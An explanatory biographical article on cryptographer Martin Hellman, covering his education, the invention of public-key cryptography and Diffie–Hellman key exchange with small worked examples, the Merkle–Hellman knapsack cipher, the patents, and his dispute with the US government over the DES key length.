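# Martin Hellman: from public-key cryptography to the risk of nuclear war

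## Hellman's education, posts and first encounter with cryptography

Martin Hellman (born October 1945) is an American electrical engineer and professor emeritus at Stanford University. In the 1970s, he invented public-key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie and Ralph Merkle. This family of methods lets people communicate in secret without having shared a secret beforehand. He and Diffie received the 2015 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for that work. Since the 1980s, he has worked mainly on the risk of nuclear war. In both fields, he asks much the same question about how long people can go on trusting a safeguard that has not failed yet. In *An Interview with Martin Hellman* (2017), recorded for the Association for Computing Machinery's series on Turing Award winners, he applied his reasoning about nuclear deterrence (preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation)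 to the mathematics behind public-key cryptography. He argued that two or three uneventful decades are weak evidence that nobody will ever find a way to break it.

### Degrees and posts

Hellman grew up in the Bronx, and his father taught physics in New York City high schools. From 1959 to 1962 Hellman attended the Bronx High School of Science, where an uncle taught him physics. In his last year there he took up amateur radio, which led him to electrical engineering. He earned a bachelor's degree in the subject from New York University in 1966. As a senior he won a prize for a student paper that treated a car and its driver as a feedback loop. The driver steers left when the car drifts right, and if alcohol delays the correction enough, the car starts to weave.

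Stanford University's *Martin E. Hellman*, an oral history from 2020, gives the dates that follow. Hellman took a master's degree in 1967 and a doctorate in 1969, both in electrical engineering at Stanford. He worked at IBM's Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, from 1968 to 1969, taught at MIT as an assistant professor from 1969 to 1971, and then returned to Stanford, where he stayed on the regular faculty until he became emeritus in 1996. The year at IBM overlaps with the doctorate because, as he told the ACM, he had finished the work in 1968 but had not yet paid Stanford enough money to get the degree. (The summary of the Stanford oral history has him completing the research at IBM.)

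Hellman had not planned to teach. When his doctoral adviser suggested it, he said he didn't want to be poor; he was thinking of his father's salary and didn't know what engineering professors could earn from consulting. He planned to go into industry, stay single until 35 and see the world at a company's expense. But he married at 21, and with a first child on the way, the travel lost its appeal. He reconsidered teaching, and his thesis was good enough to get him the job at MIT.

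His later affiliations relate to the risk of nuclear war. *Martin Hellman*, a profile from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), dates his affiliation there to October 2012. *Martin Hellman*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, lists him as an adjunct senior fellow for nuclear risk analysis.

### The thesis

Hellman wrote his thesis, *Learning with Finite Memory*, under the information theorist Thomas Cover. He explains it with a trick coin that lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, whose owner wants to know which before betting. With unlimited memory, the owner can toss the coin a thousand times, count the heads, and bet on heads if, say, 740 tosses come up heads. Hellman studied the best anyone can do with a memory too small to hold the count, such as a two-bit memory, which has only four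 states.

One obvious design puts the four states in a row. The machine moves one step right on heads and one step left on tails, staying put if the move would take it past the end, and guesses "heads-heavy" whenever it is in the right-hand half. If the coin does favour heads, the machine spends three times as long in each state as in the one to its left in the long run, giving a ratio of 1 : 3 : 9 : 27. It is therefore in the wrong half for 4 parts out of 40, an error rate of 10%.

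A small change greatly reduces the error. When a toss would move the machine inwards from an end state, it now moves only occasionally, at random. The ratio between the two ends stays at 27 to 1, because the chance of moving is reduced equally at both, but the machine spends almost no time in the middle. The error rate falls towards 1 in 28, or about 3.6%. Hellman proved a lower bound on the error of any such machine, and for four states and this coin, with both possibilities equally likely at the start, the bound is exactly 1 in 28. The modified machine can therefore come as close to the best possible performance as one likes. He also treated the general case, with any two probability distributions in place of the two coins. He told the ACM that the result caused a stir because there are few problems where people know both the best possible performance and how to get it.

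### How Hellman came to cryptography

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling and unscrambling a message, controlled by a secret number called the key. In a conventional cipher, the only kind in the open literature before 1976, the sender and receiver use the same key. Cryptographers assume that an enemy will eventually learn how the cipher works, by capturing a machine or reading a published standard, so secrecy must depend only on the key.

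At IBM Hellman worked on pattern recognition and did no cryptography himself. But IBM had just hired Horst Feistel to start a research effort in the subject and, having no better place to put him, had put him in Hellman's department. The two had lunch together, and Feistel explained how classical ciphers worked and how people broke them. One that stuck with Hellman was the running-key cipher, in which the key is a passage from a book. Count the letters as numbers, from A = 0 to Z = 25, and add message and key letter by letter, starting again from 0 after 25. With the message ATTACK and the opening of the Bible ("In the beginning") as key, the result is:

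| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | A | T | T | A | C | K |
| Key | I | N | T | H | E | B |
| Ciphertext | I | G | M | H | G | L |

The key is as long as the message and never repeats, so the system looks unbreakable. Feistel attacked it by guessing a probable word. The codebreaker assumes that THE occurs somewhere in the message or the key, and subtracts it from the ciphertext at each position. Here the four possible positions give PZI, NFD, TAC and OZH, of which only TAC could be part of an English word. Guessing that the word is ATTACK and subtracting it gives INTHEB, which is plainly the start of a sentence. Hellman said the trick "just blew my mind."

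The lunches also gave him a commercial argument for cryptography, since IBM was spending good money on it and there was probably a market outside government. By the time of the 1976 paper, he and Diffie expected commercial encryption to be a big business within five years, or ten at most. It took about twice that long, as he told an interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Martin Hellman* (2011).

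At MIT, Peter Elias, an early contributor to information theory, gave Hellman a paper by Claude Shannon, the field's founder. Information theory is the mathematics of coding messages, and most people in the field knew two uses for it: correcting transmission errors and compressing data. Shannon, who had worked on cryptography during the Second World War, showed that it also applied to secrecy. The running-key attack, for example, works only because English is predictable, with some words appearing often and most strings of letters never appearing. Information theory measures that kind of predictability. Hellman saw from the paper that he already had the tools for cryptography and would not have to change fields to work on it.

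Hellman also names David Kahn's history *The Codebreakers* (1967) as an influence. Kahn spoke at an information theory symposium that Hellman attended in 1969. All of this rests on Hellman's own recollection decades later, though the 2011 and 2017 interviews agree about Feistel and Shannon. Others in the field also give these two men a large place. In *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, Alan Konheim starts from a 1948 paper by Shannon and a 1971 patent by Feistel, which he treats as seminal.

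Hellman's colleagues thought the idea was foolish, and nearly all gave the same two reasons. First, they doubted that a lone professor could find anything the National Security Agency (NSA) didn't already know. The agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had an enormous budget and decades of work behind it. Second, they said that if he did find something good, the government would classify it. In *Work on Cryptography*, an account on his Stanford website, Hellman says he answered the first objection by arguing that it didn't matter what the agency knew in secret, because credit goes to whoever publishes first. He had no good answer to the second and decided to deal with the problem when it arose.

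The first reply is sound as an argument about credit, but it gives no reason to expect that an outsider would discover anything. Hellman has since conceded something similar, writing that he was drawn to the subject for reasons he can't explain and that his arguments were rationalizations for what he was going to do anyway. The second worry was also fair, since the NSA did later object to his publishing. The doubters judged the commercial side less well. Jim Omura, an information theorist at UCLA, was among those who thought Hellman was crazy, but he later left to start a company based on public-key cryptography. Hellman remembers the company selling for about $35 million.

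For several years cryptography remained a sideline for Hellman. His research money was for other parts of information theory, and he did not feel ready to propose a project on ciphers, so he worked on them in his free time. In the list of papers in Stanford University's *Martin Hellman*, the entries for 1974 and 1975 deal with error detection, source coding and the behaviour of a type of radio network, and the first on cryptography is the 1976 paper with Diffie. At conferences, people from the NSA told him they would love to hire him as a consultant. He said he would love to know what they knew but would not accept limits on publishing things he came up with independently, so they could not hire him.

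### Meeting Diffie

Whitfield Diffie had a mathematics degree from MIT, no academic post, and an interest in secret communication that went back to 1965. He had been travelling around the United States, talking to anyone who would discuss cryptography. In the summer of 1974 he and his wife went to Yorktown Heights to see a friend who worked for Konheim, then head of IBM's mathematics group. Konheim was under a secrecy order and could tell Diffie very little. But Diffie recalls in *Communications of the ACM*'s *Q&A* that Konheim mentioned Hellman had visited a few months earlier, had also left with nothing, and was worth looking up at Stanford, "because two people can work on a problem better than one."

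Diffie telephoned that autumn, and Hellman set aside half an hour. They talked for about two hours in Hellman's office, until he had to go home to look after his daughters. Diffie came along, he and his wife stayed for dinner, and the two men talked until around eleven at night. Hellman told the Computer History Museum that he enjoyed it partly because he had someone to talk to who didn't say he was crazy. He found a small amount of money in a research grant to keep Diffie at Stanford, and they worked together for the next four years. Diffie was technically a graduate student, though the two were about the same age.

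### The key distribution problem

They kept running into the key distribution problem, the difficulty of getting the same secret key to two people who have no safe channel between them. A cipher protects a message on an open telephone line or radio link only if both people already have the key. They can't send the key over that same line, because an eavesdropper would pick it up and read everything afterwards. *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper, gives a private courier or registered mail as examples of other ways to send it. Both are slow and require two people to plan their first private conversation in advance.

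Armies and governments had long tolerated this, partly because of how they are organised. A message from a private in one battalion to a private in another goes up through sergeants and captains and back down. A strict hierarchy of 100 people, where each person talks only to an immediate superior and immediate subordinates, has 99 links and so needs only 99 keys.

In business any two people may want to talk. If each pair needs its own key, so that nobody else in the group can read their messages, then each of *n* people must hold *n* − 1 keys, one for every other person. Multiplying gives *n*(*n* − 1), but that counts each key twice, once at either end, so the number of different keys is

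*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If every pair of people needs its own key, 100 people need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 keys, each of which has to reach two people safely. For 1,000 people the number is 499,500. For a million it is about 500 billion, and the next person to join needs a million new keys to talk to everybody. Hellman, who rounds the count to "n squared over two," called the prospect "horrendous." He was thinking about ordinary commerce, where a shop can't send a courier to every customer beforehand. He remembers saying around then that people might one day buy a loaf of bread by electronic funds transfer.

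A key distribution center was already one way to reduce the number of keys. Each person shares one long-term key with a trusted office. When two people want to talk, the office creates a new key for that conversation and sends it to each of them, enciphered under the key it shares with that person. A hundred people then need 100 long-term keys instead of 4,950. But the center has the key to every conversation, so anyone who breaks into it, or can compel it to cooperate, can read them all. Hellman told the Computer History Museum that the scheme is less elegant and less secure than public-key cryptography, "but it would have worked." He and Diffie wanted a seemingly impossible way for two people to agree on a key over the open line itself while an eavesdropper listened to every word.

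## Agreeing on a secret key in public

In November 1976, Diffie and Hellman published such a method in *New Directions in Cryptography*, which had no other authors. The paper proposed public-key encryption, digital signatures and a key exchange, but gave a practical method only for the key exchange.

### What the 1976 paper proposed

In public-key encryption, each person has one key for enciphering and another for deciphering. Alice puts her enciphering key in a public directory and keeps her deciphering key secret. Anyone can then send her a message that only she can read, so each person needs only one pair of keys. Because the two keys undo each other, the public key determines the secret one. The system is therefore safe only if calculating the secret key from the public one would take impossibly long. Diffie and Hellman gave 10<sup>100</sup> computer instructions as an example.

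Diffie and Hellman had no good system of this kind and described the problem as "still largely open." Their one mathematical example, which they called "unfortunately useless," used a square table of *n* × *n* bits as the public key and its inverse as the secret key. Enciphering takes about *n*² operations and finding the inverse takes about *n*³, so a codebreaker has to work only *n* times as hard as an honest user. To make the codebreaker's job a million times harder than their own, users would have to encipher messages in million-bit blocks. Diffie and Hellman also suggested a "one-way compiler," which would turn a readable enciphering program into one so confusing that nobody could work out how to reverse it, but they didn't build one.

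A digital signature is a mark on a message that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. Diffie and Hellman were thinking of disputes in which, for example, a stockbroker forges a client's order, or a client disowns a real order after losing money on it. A conventional cipher can't settle such a dispute because both sides hold the same key, so either could have written the message. With public-key encryption, Alice could sign a message by applying her secret deciphering key to it. Anyone could then check the signature by applying her public key to recover the message.

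That had to wait for a working public-key cipher. In the meantime, the paper described a partial solution from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. For each bit of a future message, the signer picks two random strings, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. She scrambles all the strings with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and gives the receiver the results. To sign, she reveals the string that stands for each bit of the message, and the receiver scrambles it and checks that it matches the version she gave earlier. Each string is about 100 bits long, so the signed message is about 100 times as long as the original.

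Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT supplied the missing cipher, RSA, in 1977. A small version has the public key 55 and 3, and the secret key 27. To encipher the number 2, Bob cubes it and sends 8. Alice raises 8 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 2. To sign the number 2, she raises it to the 27th power, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 18. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 18 and dividing by 55, which leaves the remainder 2. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 × 11 can work out the secret key, so real RSA keys use numbers that are too large to factor. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), calls RSA the first fully practical public-key algorithm.

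An early reviewer of the 1976 paper, J. S. Joel, was "unconvinced" by its techniques, according to the web page *Some Quotes*. That doubt was reasonable for the encryption schemes, but the key exchange worked.

### The key exchange in small numbers

The method uses remainders: "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. Alice and Bob first agree, in the open, on a prime number *p* = 23 and a base *g* = 5. They then do the following:

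| Step | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a secret number | 6 | 15 |
| Raise 5 to that power and send the remainder | 5<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 8 | 5<sup>15</sup> mod 23 = 19 |
| Raise the number received to one's own secret power | 19<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 2 | 8<sup>15</sup> mod 23 = 2 |

Both get 2 because both have computed 5<sup>6 × 15</sup>, or 5<sup>90</sup>, mod 23. They can now use 2 as the key to an ordinary cipher, though neither has sent 6, 15 or 2 over the line.

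An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying the two public values gives 8 × 19 mod 23 = 14, which is the remainder of 5<sup>21</sup>. The exponent 21 is the sum of the secret numbers, but computing the key requires their product. The obvious alternative is to recover one of the secrets by finding which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. With ordinary powers, the eavesdropper could narrow down the answer by guessing, since a guess that is too high gives a result that is too high. But remainders rise and fall irregularly, as the first six powers of 5 mod 23 show, which are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8.

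In this example, she finds Alice's secret on the sixth try, and she would never need more than 22. Real primes must be far larger, but Alice and Bob can still compute high powers quickly by repeated squaring. To raise 5 to the 18th power, they square four times to get 5<sup>16</sup> and multiply by 5<sup>2</sup>, for five multiplications in all. For a prime of *b* bits, they need at most 2*b* multiplications. The best attack Diffie and Hellman knew took about √*p* steps, or 2<sup>*b*/2</sup>. With a 200-bit prime, Alice and Bob each need at most 400 multiplications per power. The eavesdropper needs about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take more than 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

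The 200-bit figure was much too optimistic. The paper assumed that the best known attack was close to the best possible, but mathematicians have since developed far faster ones for this kind of arithmetic. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues broke exchanges that used 512-bit primes, which some websites still accepted, and estimated that a national intelligence agency had the resources to do the same at 1,024 bits. Most of the work in their attack depends only on the prime, so after doing it once for a prime that many websites share, an attacker can break each further conversation with little extra computation. The usual advice is now to use primes of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits.

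Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is hard, and Diffie and Hellman did not prove that an eavesdropper has to solve it. They wrote only that they saw no way to get the key from the public values without first finding one of the secrets. Cryptographers still treat this as an assumption.

### How the exchange can fail

In the basic exchange, Alice can't verify who she is exchanging values with. Suppose an impostor between her and Bob chooses the secret number 3 and replaces the values they send each other with 5<sup>3</sup> mod 23 = 10. Alice computes the key 10<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 6, and Bob computes 10<sup>15</sup> mod 23 = 5. The impostor can compute both keys without solving a discrete logarithm, since 8<sup>3</sup> mod 23 is 6 and 19<sup>3</sup> mod 23 is 5. The impostor can then decipher each message from Alice, read it, and encipher it again for Bob.

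Diffie and Hellman's remedy was a protected public file listing each person's public value beside a name and address. Each user would register once, in person. Websites now use certificates instead. A certificate authority (a company or other body that browsers trust) signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given site. The site then signs its half of the exchange.

A badly chosen prime also makes the exchange easy to break. Hellman and his student Stephen Pohlig worked out the attack, now called the Pohlig–Hellman algorithm, and the 1976 paper already cited their work. The attack depends on the factors of *p* − 1. Take *p* = 2,311, for which *p* − 1 = 2,310 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11. To learn what remainder Alice's secret leaves when divided by 7, the attacker raises her public value to the power 2,310/7 = 330. The result can take only seven values, one for each possible remainder.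 The remainders for all five factors together determine the secret, and finding them takes at most 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 = 28 trials, while plain search could take 2,310. Users can defend against the attack by picking a large prime for which *p* − 1 is twice another prime. The number 23 has this form, since 22 = 2 × 11, but it is far too small to use.

Choosing primes carefully does not protect against a large quantum computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both factoring and discrete logarithms efficiently. In the example above, 8 is 5<sup>6</sup>, so the quantity 5<sup>*u*</sup> × 8<sup>*v*</sup> mod 23 stays the same whenever *v* goes up by 1 and *u* goes down by 6. A quantum computer can find that repeating pattern without trying the powers one at a time, and the pattern reveals the 6. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning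 Really Means*, reports the usual assumption that such machines may exist in five to ten years, while Bellovin notes that predictions differ widely on when or even whether they will. The threat begins earlier for anything that must stay secret for decades, because an enemy can record the traffic now and decipher it later.

### Where the method stands in December 2026

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the 1976 version of the exchange as "essentially gone" from web encryption and from SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers. Its successor, which Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller made possible in 1985, keeps the same steps but replaces remainders with points on an elliptic curve. The faster attacks on remainders don't work on well-chosen curves. The best published attack on these curves takes a number of steps that is roughly the square root of the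 number of points, the rate of growth Diffie and Hellman had hoped for in their own system. Breaking a 256-bit curve therefore takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, and its keys are much shorter than those of the original method.

Shor's algorithm breaks the elliptic-curve version too, so governments and companies are replacing it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released its first three finalised post-quantum standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes the agency's approach to moving products to these standards. ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys, works more like the public-key encryption that the 1976 paper left as an open problem than like that paper's key exchange. Alice sends a public key, and Bob uses it to encrypt a random secret, which he sends back. Google's *Keeping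 HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) urges websites to combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519. The final key depends on both, so an attacker has to break both.

AI companies have recently added to the pressure to switch. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that American firms had disclosed AI discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought," mainly because an NSA advisory told operators to look for them but did not mention RSA or larger curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, since earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA.

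Hurst's objection weakens Valsorda's main argument, but there is other evidence. Martin (2026) reports in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from "a reliable source" that someone had broken P-256, a common 256-bit curve. Schneier didn't know the details, and cryptographers call a system "broken" even when an attack is only faster than it should be. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, but Google may simply be following the NSA. The public evidence doesn't show whether anyone can now break an elliptic-curve exchange in practice.

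The replacement, ML-KEM, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the structured lattices that ML-KEM uses. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends continuing the switch, because much smaller quantum computers could break the older systems.

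### Merkle's puzzles and the secret work at GCHQ

Ralph Merkle began working on the same problem in 1974, as a student at Berkeley who didn't know Diffie or Hellman. In his scheme, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles. Each is a short enciphered message that contains a serial number and a key, and takes about a million steps to break. Bob picks one at random, breaks it, and sends the serial number back in the open. Alice looks up the key that goes with it. An eavesdropper sees the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, so she has to break half a million of them on average.

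The scheme shows that two strangers can agree on a key in public, but it is clumsy. If the honest users do *n* units of work, the eavesdropper needs only about *n*², and Alice has to transmit all the puzzles. Diffie and Hellman calculated that if the setup messages were limited to one megabit, the eavesdropper's work would be only about 10,000 times the users'. *A Matter of Agreement*, an essay on the Turing Award, cites a 2008 proof by Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody-Ghidary that no scheme of this kind can force the eavesdropper to do more than about *n*² work if it treats the scrambling function as a black box.

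In their 1976 paper, Diffie and Hellman credited Merkle with independent work on distributing keys over an insecure channel, and John Gill of Stanford with suggesting the function behind the exchange, which raises a number to a power and takes the remainder. Hellman later argued that the method should be called "Diffie–Hellman–Merkle key exchange" because it is a public key distribution system, "a concept developed by Merkle." He wanted the name to recognise Merkle's "equal contribution to the invention of public key cryptography." His argument is good if the name is meant to honour the concept, but Diffie and Hellman have the stronger claim to the particular calculation, since Merkle's puzzles use no discrete logarithms.

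Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already invented these methods in secret. James Ellis had worked out by 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible. Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange soon afterwards. The British government kept their work secret until 1997, so it contributed nothing to the public research. Hellman's sceptical colleagues were therefore right that a secret agency could be ahead of him, although the agency was British. Most of the credit has still gone to those who published first, including Diffie, Hellman and Merkle, who reinvented public-key cryptography and made it public.

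### The knapsack cipher

Merkle joined Hellman at Stanford, and in 1978 they published a public-key cipher of their own. It relies on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The problem is hard in general but easy if each number is larger than the sum of all those before it, as in 2, 3, 7, 15. To make 24, we start with 15, which leaves 9, and then take 7, which leaves 2. We skip 3 because it is too large, and take 2.

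Merkle and Hellman disguised an easy list as a hard one. Alice multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31, which gives 3, 20, 26, 7. She publishes this list. To send the bits 1011, Bob adds the first, third and fourth numbers and sends 36. Alice multiplies 36 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets 396 mod 31 = 24. She then solves the easy problem above and reads off 1011. An eavesdropper has only the disguised list and the total. Real lists had about a hundred numbers, so there were far too many combinations to try.

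Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, broke the basic version in 1982 without solving the general knapsack problem. The smallest numbers on Alice's easy list have to be tiny compared with her modulus (31 in the example), and this leaves a trace in the public list. Shamir could use this trace to efficiently find a multiplier and modulus that turned the public list back into an easy one, even if they weren't the ones Alice had used. Merkle had offered $100 for breaking the basic cipher, and he then offered $1,000 for breaking a stronger version that repeats the disguise several times. Ernest Brickell won the second prize in 1984.

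In their 1976 paper, Diffie and Hellman suggested the knapsack problem as a one-way function, but warned that the theory showed only that its worst cases were probably hard. It did not show that any particular list would be hard, including one built from an easy list.

### The patents and the Turing Award

Stanford obtained two US patents on this work in 1980. One covers the key exchange and names Hellman, Diffie and Merkle as inventors. The other describes the knapsack cipher and names Hellman and Merkle, and its owners interpreted it as covering public-key encryption in general, including RSA. MIT held a separate patent on RSA and licensed it to RSA Data Security, which RSA's three inventors had founded. RSA Data Security disputed Stanford's claims.

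In 1990 the company agreed to pool the patents with Cylink, the firm that Jim Omura had left UCLA to start. In the mid-1990s the two companies fought in court over whose patents were valid and who needed a licence from whom. They ended the pool in 1995 and later settled. Stanford's patents expired in 1997.

Opponents of the patents had some good arguments. Shamir and Brickell had broken the one cipher that the broader patent described in detail. Opponents could also question the timing of the key exchange patent, because US law allowed inventors only a year to apply after making an invention public. Stanford applied in September 1977, ten months after the paper came out, but according to its first page, Diffie and Hellman had presented parts of the paper at conferences in June 1975 and June 1976. The patent's validity therefore depended largely on what they had disclosed there.

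Diffie and Hellman received the 2015 Turing Award, which came with $1 million from Google (CISAC, *Stanford cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman win ACM A.M. Turing Award*). The award citation, quoted in Johansen's *Turing Award goes to Security* (2016), credits their 1976 paper with introducing the ideas of public-key cryptography and digital signatures, "the foundation for most regularly-used security protocols on the Internet today."

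Merkle did not share the award, though he had shared earlier prizes with Diffie and Hellman, including the first Paris Kanellakis Award in 1996 and the Hamming Medal in 2010. *A Matter of Agreement* suggests that the committee singled out the key exchange, which Merkle had not helped to devise, but considers his place on the patent a strong reason to include him. It makes sense for a prize for the 1976 paper to go to Diffie and Hellman, who wrote it. The citation's claim that the paper alone introduced public-key cryptography is harder to defend, since the paper itself acknowledged that Merkle had reached part of the idea independently.

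## Challenging a government cipher, and the move to work on war and peace

While Diffie and Hellman were still looking for a way to agree on keys in public, they got into a dispute with the US government over how long a key should be. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), published the details of an IBM cipher on 17 March 1975 and asked for comments. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for sensitive but unclassified government data, and banks and other businesses adopted it too.

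DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits, mixing each block with parts of the key 16 times. The key is also 64 bits long, but 8 of those bits don't affect the scrambling, which leaves 56. Diffie and Hellman thought this was too few and worked out what it would cost to try every key.

### The cost of trying every key

The attack needs one block of a message in both its original and its enciphered form. Codebreakers can often get such a block, because business forms have a fixed layout and companies encipher press releases that they later publish. A machine deciphers the block with one key after another until the original appears. The chance that even one wrong key passes this test is only about 1 in 256, and testing a second block would expose it.

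A 56-bit key has 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, possible values. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a special-purpose chip could test a million keys a second, so one chip would need about 2,300 years to test them all. A million chips, each testing its own share of the keys, would finish in 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. In a 2019 lecture, *The Technological Imperative for Ethical Evolution*, Hellman rounds the number of keys up to 10<sup>17</sup>, which gives 100,000 seconds, a little more than a day.

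At $10 each, the chips would cost $10 million. Diffie and Hellman doubled this to $20 million in their 1977 estimate to allow for power supplies, control circuits and so on. Over five years of continuous use, such a machine costs about $11,000 a day. On average it finds the key halfway through the day-long search, so each key costs about $5,000, a figure Diffie and Hellman repeat in *Privacy and Authentication* (1979). The $10,000 per solution in Hellman's lecture is roughly the price of a full day's search. In his *Foreword* to a 1998 book on breaking DES, Diffie recalls that he first guessed $650 million and a week per key, before Hellman took up the problem "with a vengeance."

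A full 64-bit key would have multiplied the work by 256. The same machine would have needed about seven months for a complete search, and the average cost of finding a key would have risen from $5,000 to about $1.3 million. Users would hardly have noticed, because enciphering with a slightly longer key takes almost no extra computation. But by Hellman's reckoning, 64 bits would not have been safe for long. He expected the cost of computing to fall tenfold every five years, which would cancel a factor of 256 in about 12 years. Feistel had described an earlier IBM cipher with a 128-bit key, which would have made this kind of search impractical.

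Diffie and Hellman also worried that DES had no margin for error. In August 1976 they and five colleagues, including Merkle and Pohlig, looked for shortcuts to breaking it. They found one that halves the work. Flipping every bit of the key and the message flips every bit of the result, so a codebreaker who can get the right pair of messages can test two keys with one encipherment. They also found suspicious patterns in the scrambling tables, but no way to exploit them. If someone found a way to recover just 10 bits of the key, the machine would cost about $20,000 and each solution $5.

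In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, gave a better explanation for those patterns than sabotage. He disclosed that IBM had chosen the tables to resist a powerful attack that academics didn't discover until years later, and had kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA. The short key remained the cipher's main weakness.

### How the estimate held up

The National Bureau of Standards took the idea of a search machine seriously enough to have outsiders examine it. Its 1976 workshop on advances in computing used the design of such a machine as a test problem. Branstad, Gait and Katzke's report on a second workshop that September gives much less alarming figures than Diffie and Hellman's. One estimate was $72 million for a machine that would not be ready until 1990. One participant put the cost at $200 million and thought nobody would ever build it.

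Besides calculating on paper, Hellman consulted people in Stanford's integrated circuits laboratory and made a rough layout of the chip, as he told Corrigan-Gibbs in *Interview with Martin Hellman* (2014). Ordinary silicon chips used too much power, so the layout used silicon on sapphire, a less common technology. He thought the estimate might be off by a factor of up to five, but not ten, and that even a larger error would only postpone the problem until computing got cheaper.

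In 1979 he and Diffie predicted that the price would fall to $200,000 "within the decade." It took much longer. Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search* (1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine, but he did not build one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine with two partners for about $250,000. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* gives its speed as 90 billion keys a second. The machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, after covering about a quarter of the possibilities.

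| | Cost | Keys per second | Average search | Keys per second per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate published in 1977 | $20 million | 1 trillion | 10 hours | 50,000 |
| Forecast made in 1979 | $200,000 | 1 trillion | 10 hours | 5 million |
| Wiener's design, 1994 | $1 million | 2.9 trillion | 3.5 hours | 2.9 million |
| EFF machine, 1998 | $250,000 | 90 billion | 4.6 days | 360,000 |

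The EFF machine proved the main point, that a group with modest funds could break DES by trying keys. But it was a one-off, and it was about 14 times slower than the machine Diffie and Hellman had forecast would be available at the same price a decade earlier. They had expected speed per dollar to rise tenfold every five years. Between their design and Wiener's, it rose about 57-fold in 17 years, or roughly tenfold every ten years. At that slower rate, the missing 8 bits would have delayed such an attack by about 24 years.

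Wiener's figures also cast doubt on the workshop's, because soon after 1990 he designed a much cheaper machine using technology he called mature. Nobody has publicly tested the claim about what was possible in 1975. Diffie and Hellman predicted that a standard with a longer key would arrive in five to ten years. NIST issued one, with keys of at least 128 bits, in 2001. Diffie wrote that "cryptosystems have nine lives" and attributed the delay to the money already invested in DES equipment.

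### From letters to a public campaign

At first Diffie and Hellman thought the short key was a mistake and wrote to NBS, expecting a correction. NBS replied on 27 June 1975 that the cipher would "provide protection beyond the normal life cycle of the data," but did not directly address the key's size. Diffie and Hellman sent refined estimates, with no more success. After about six months, Hellman recalls, the chair of an engineering standards committee told him that he had a political problem, not a technical one, and would have to go to the newspapers and Congress.

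Hellman had come to believe that the men answering his letters had moved from the NSA to NBS and represented the NSA more than NBS. OTA, the technology research office of the US Congress, reported in 1987 that some technical staff had made such a move in the early 1970s, to join the new computer security programme at NBS. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that NBS had asked the NSA to help evaluate the cipher.

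In January 1976 Hellman met NSA employees face to face, though his accounts of how it happened differ slightly. In the 2019 lecture, he says two senior employees "paid us a visit." In the 2014 interview, he says they asked to attend a small meeting near Stanford that Paul Baran, a pioneer of computer networking, was holding on another subject. In both accounts, they warned him that if he continued, he would cause "grave harm to national security." He says they also insisted that he was wrong about the key being too short, which made no sense to him, because if 56 bits were enough, complaining that they weren't could hardly hurt the country. He took the real message to be that he was right and should keep quiet, and says that one of the two later more or less admitted it. Hellman believes he taped the meeting. A recording survives of a 1976 discussion of DES at Stanford with people from NBS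 and the NSA, but it may be of a different occasion.

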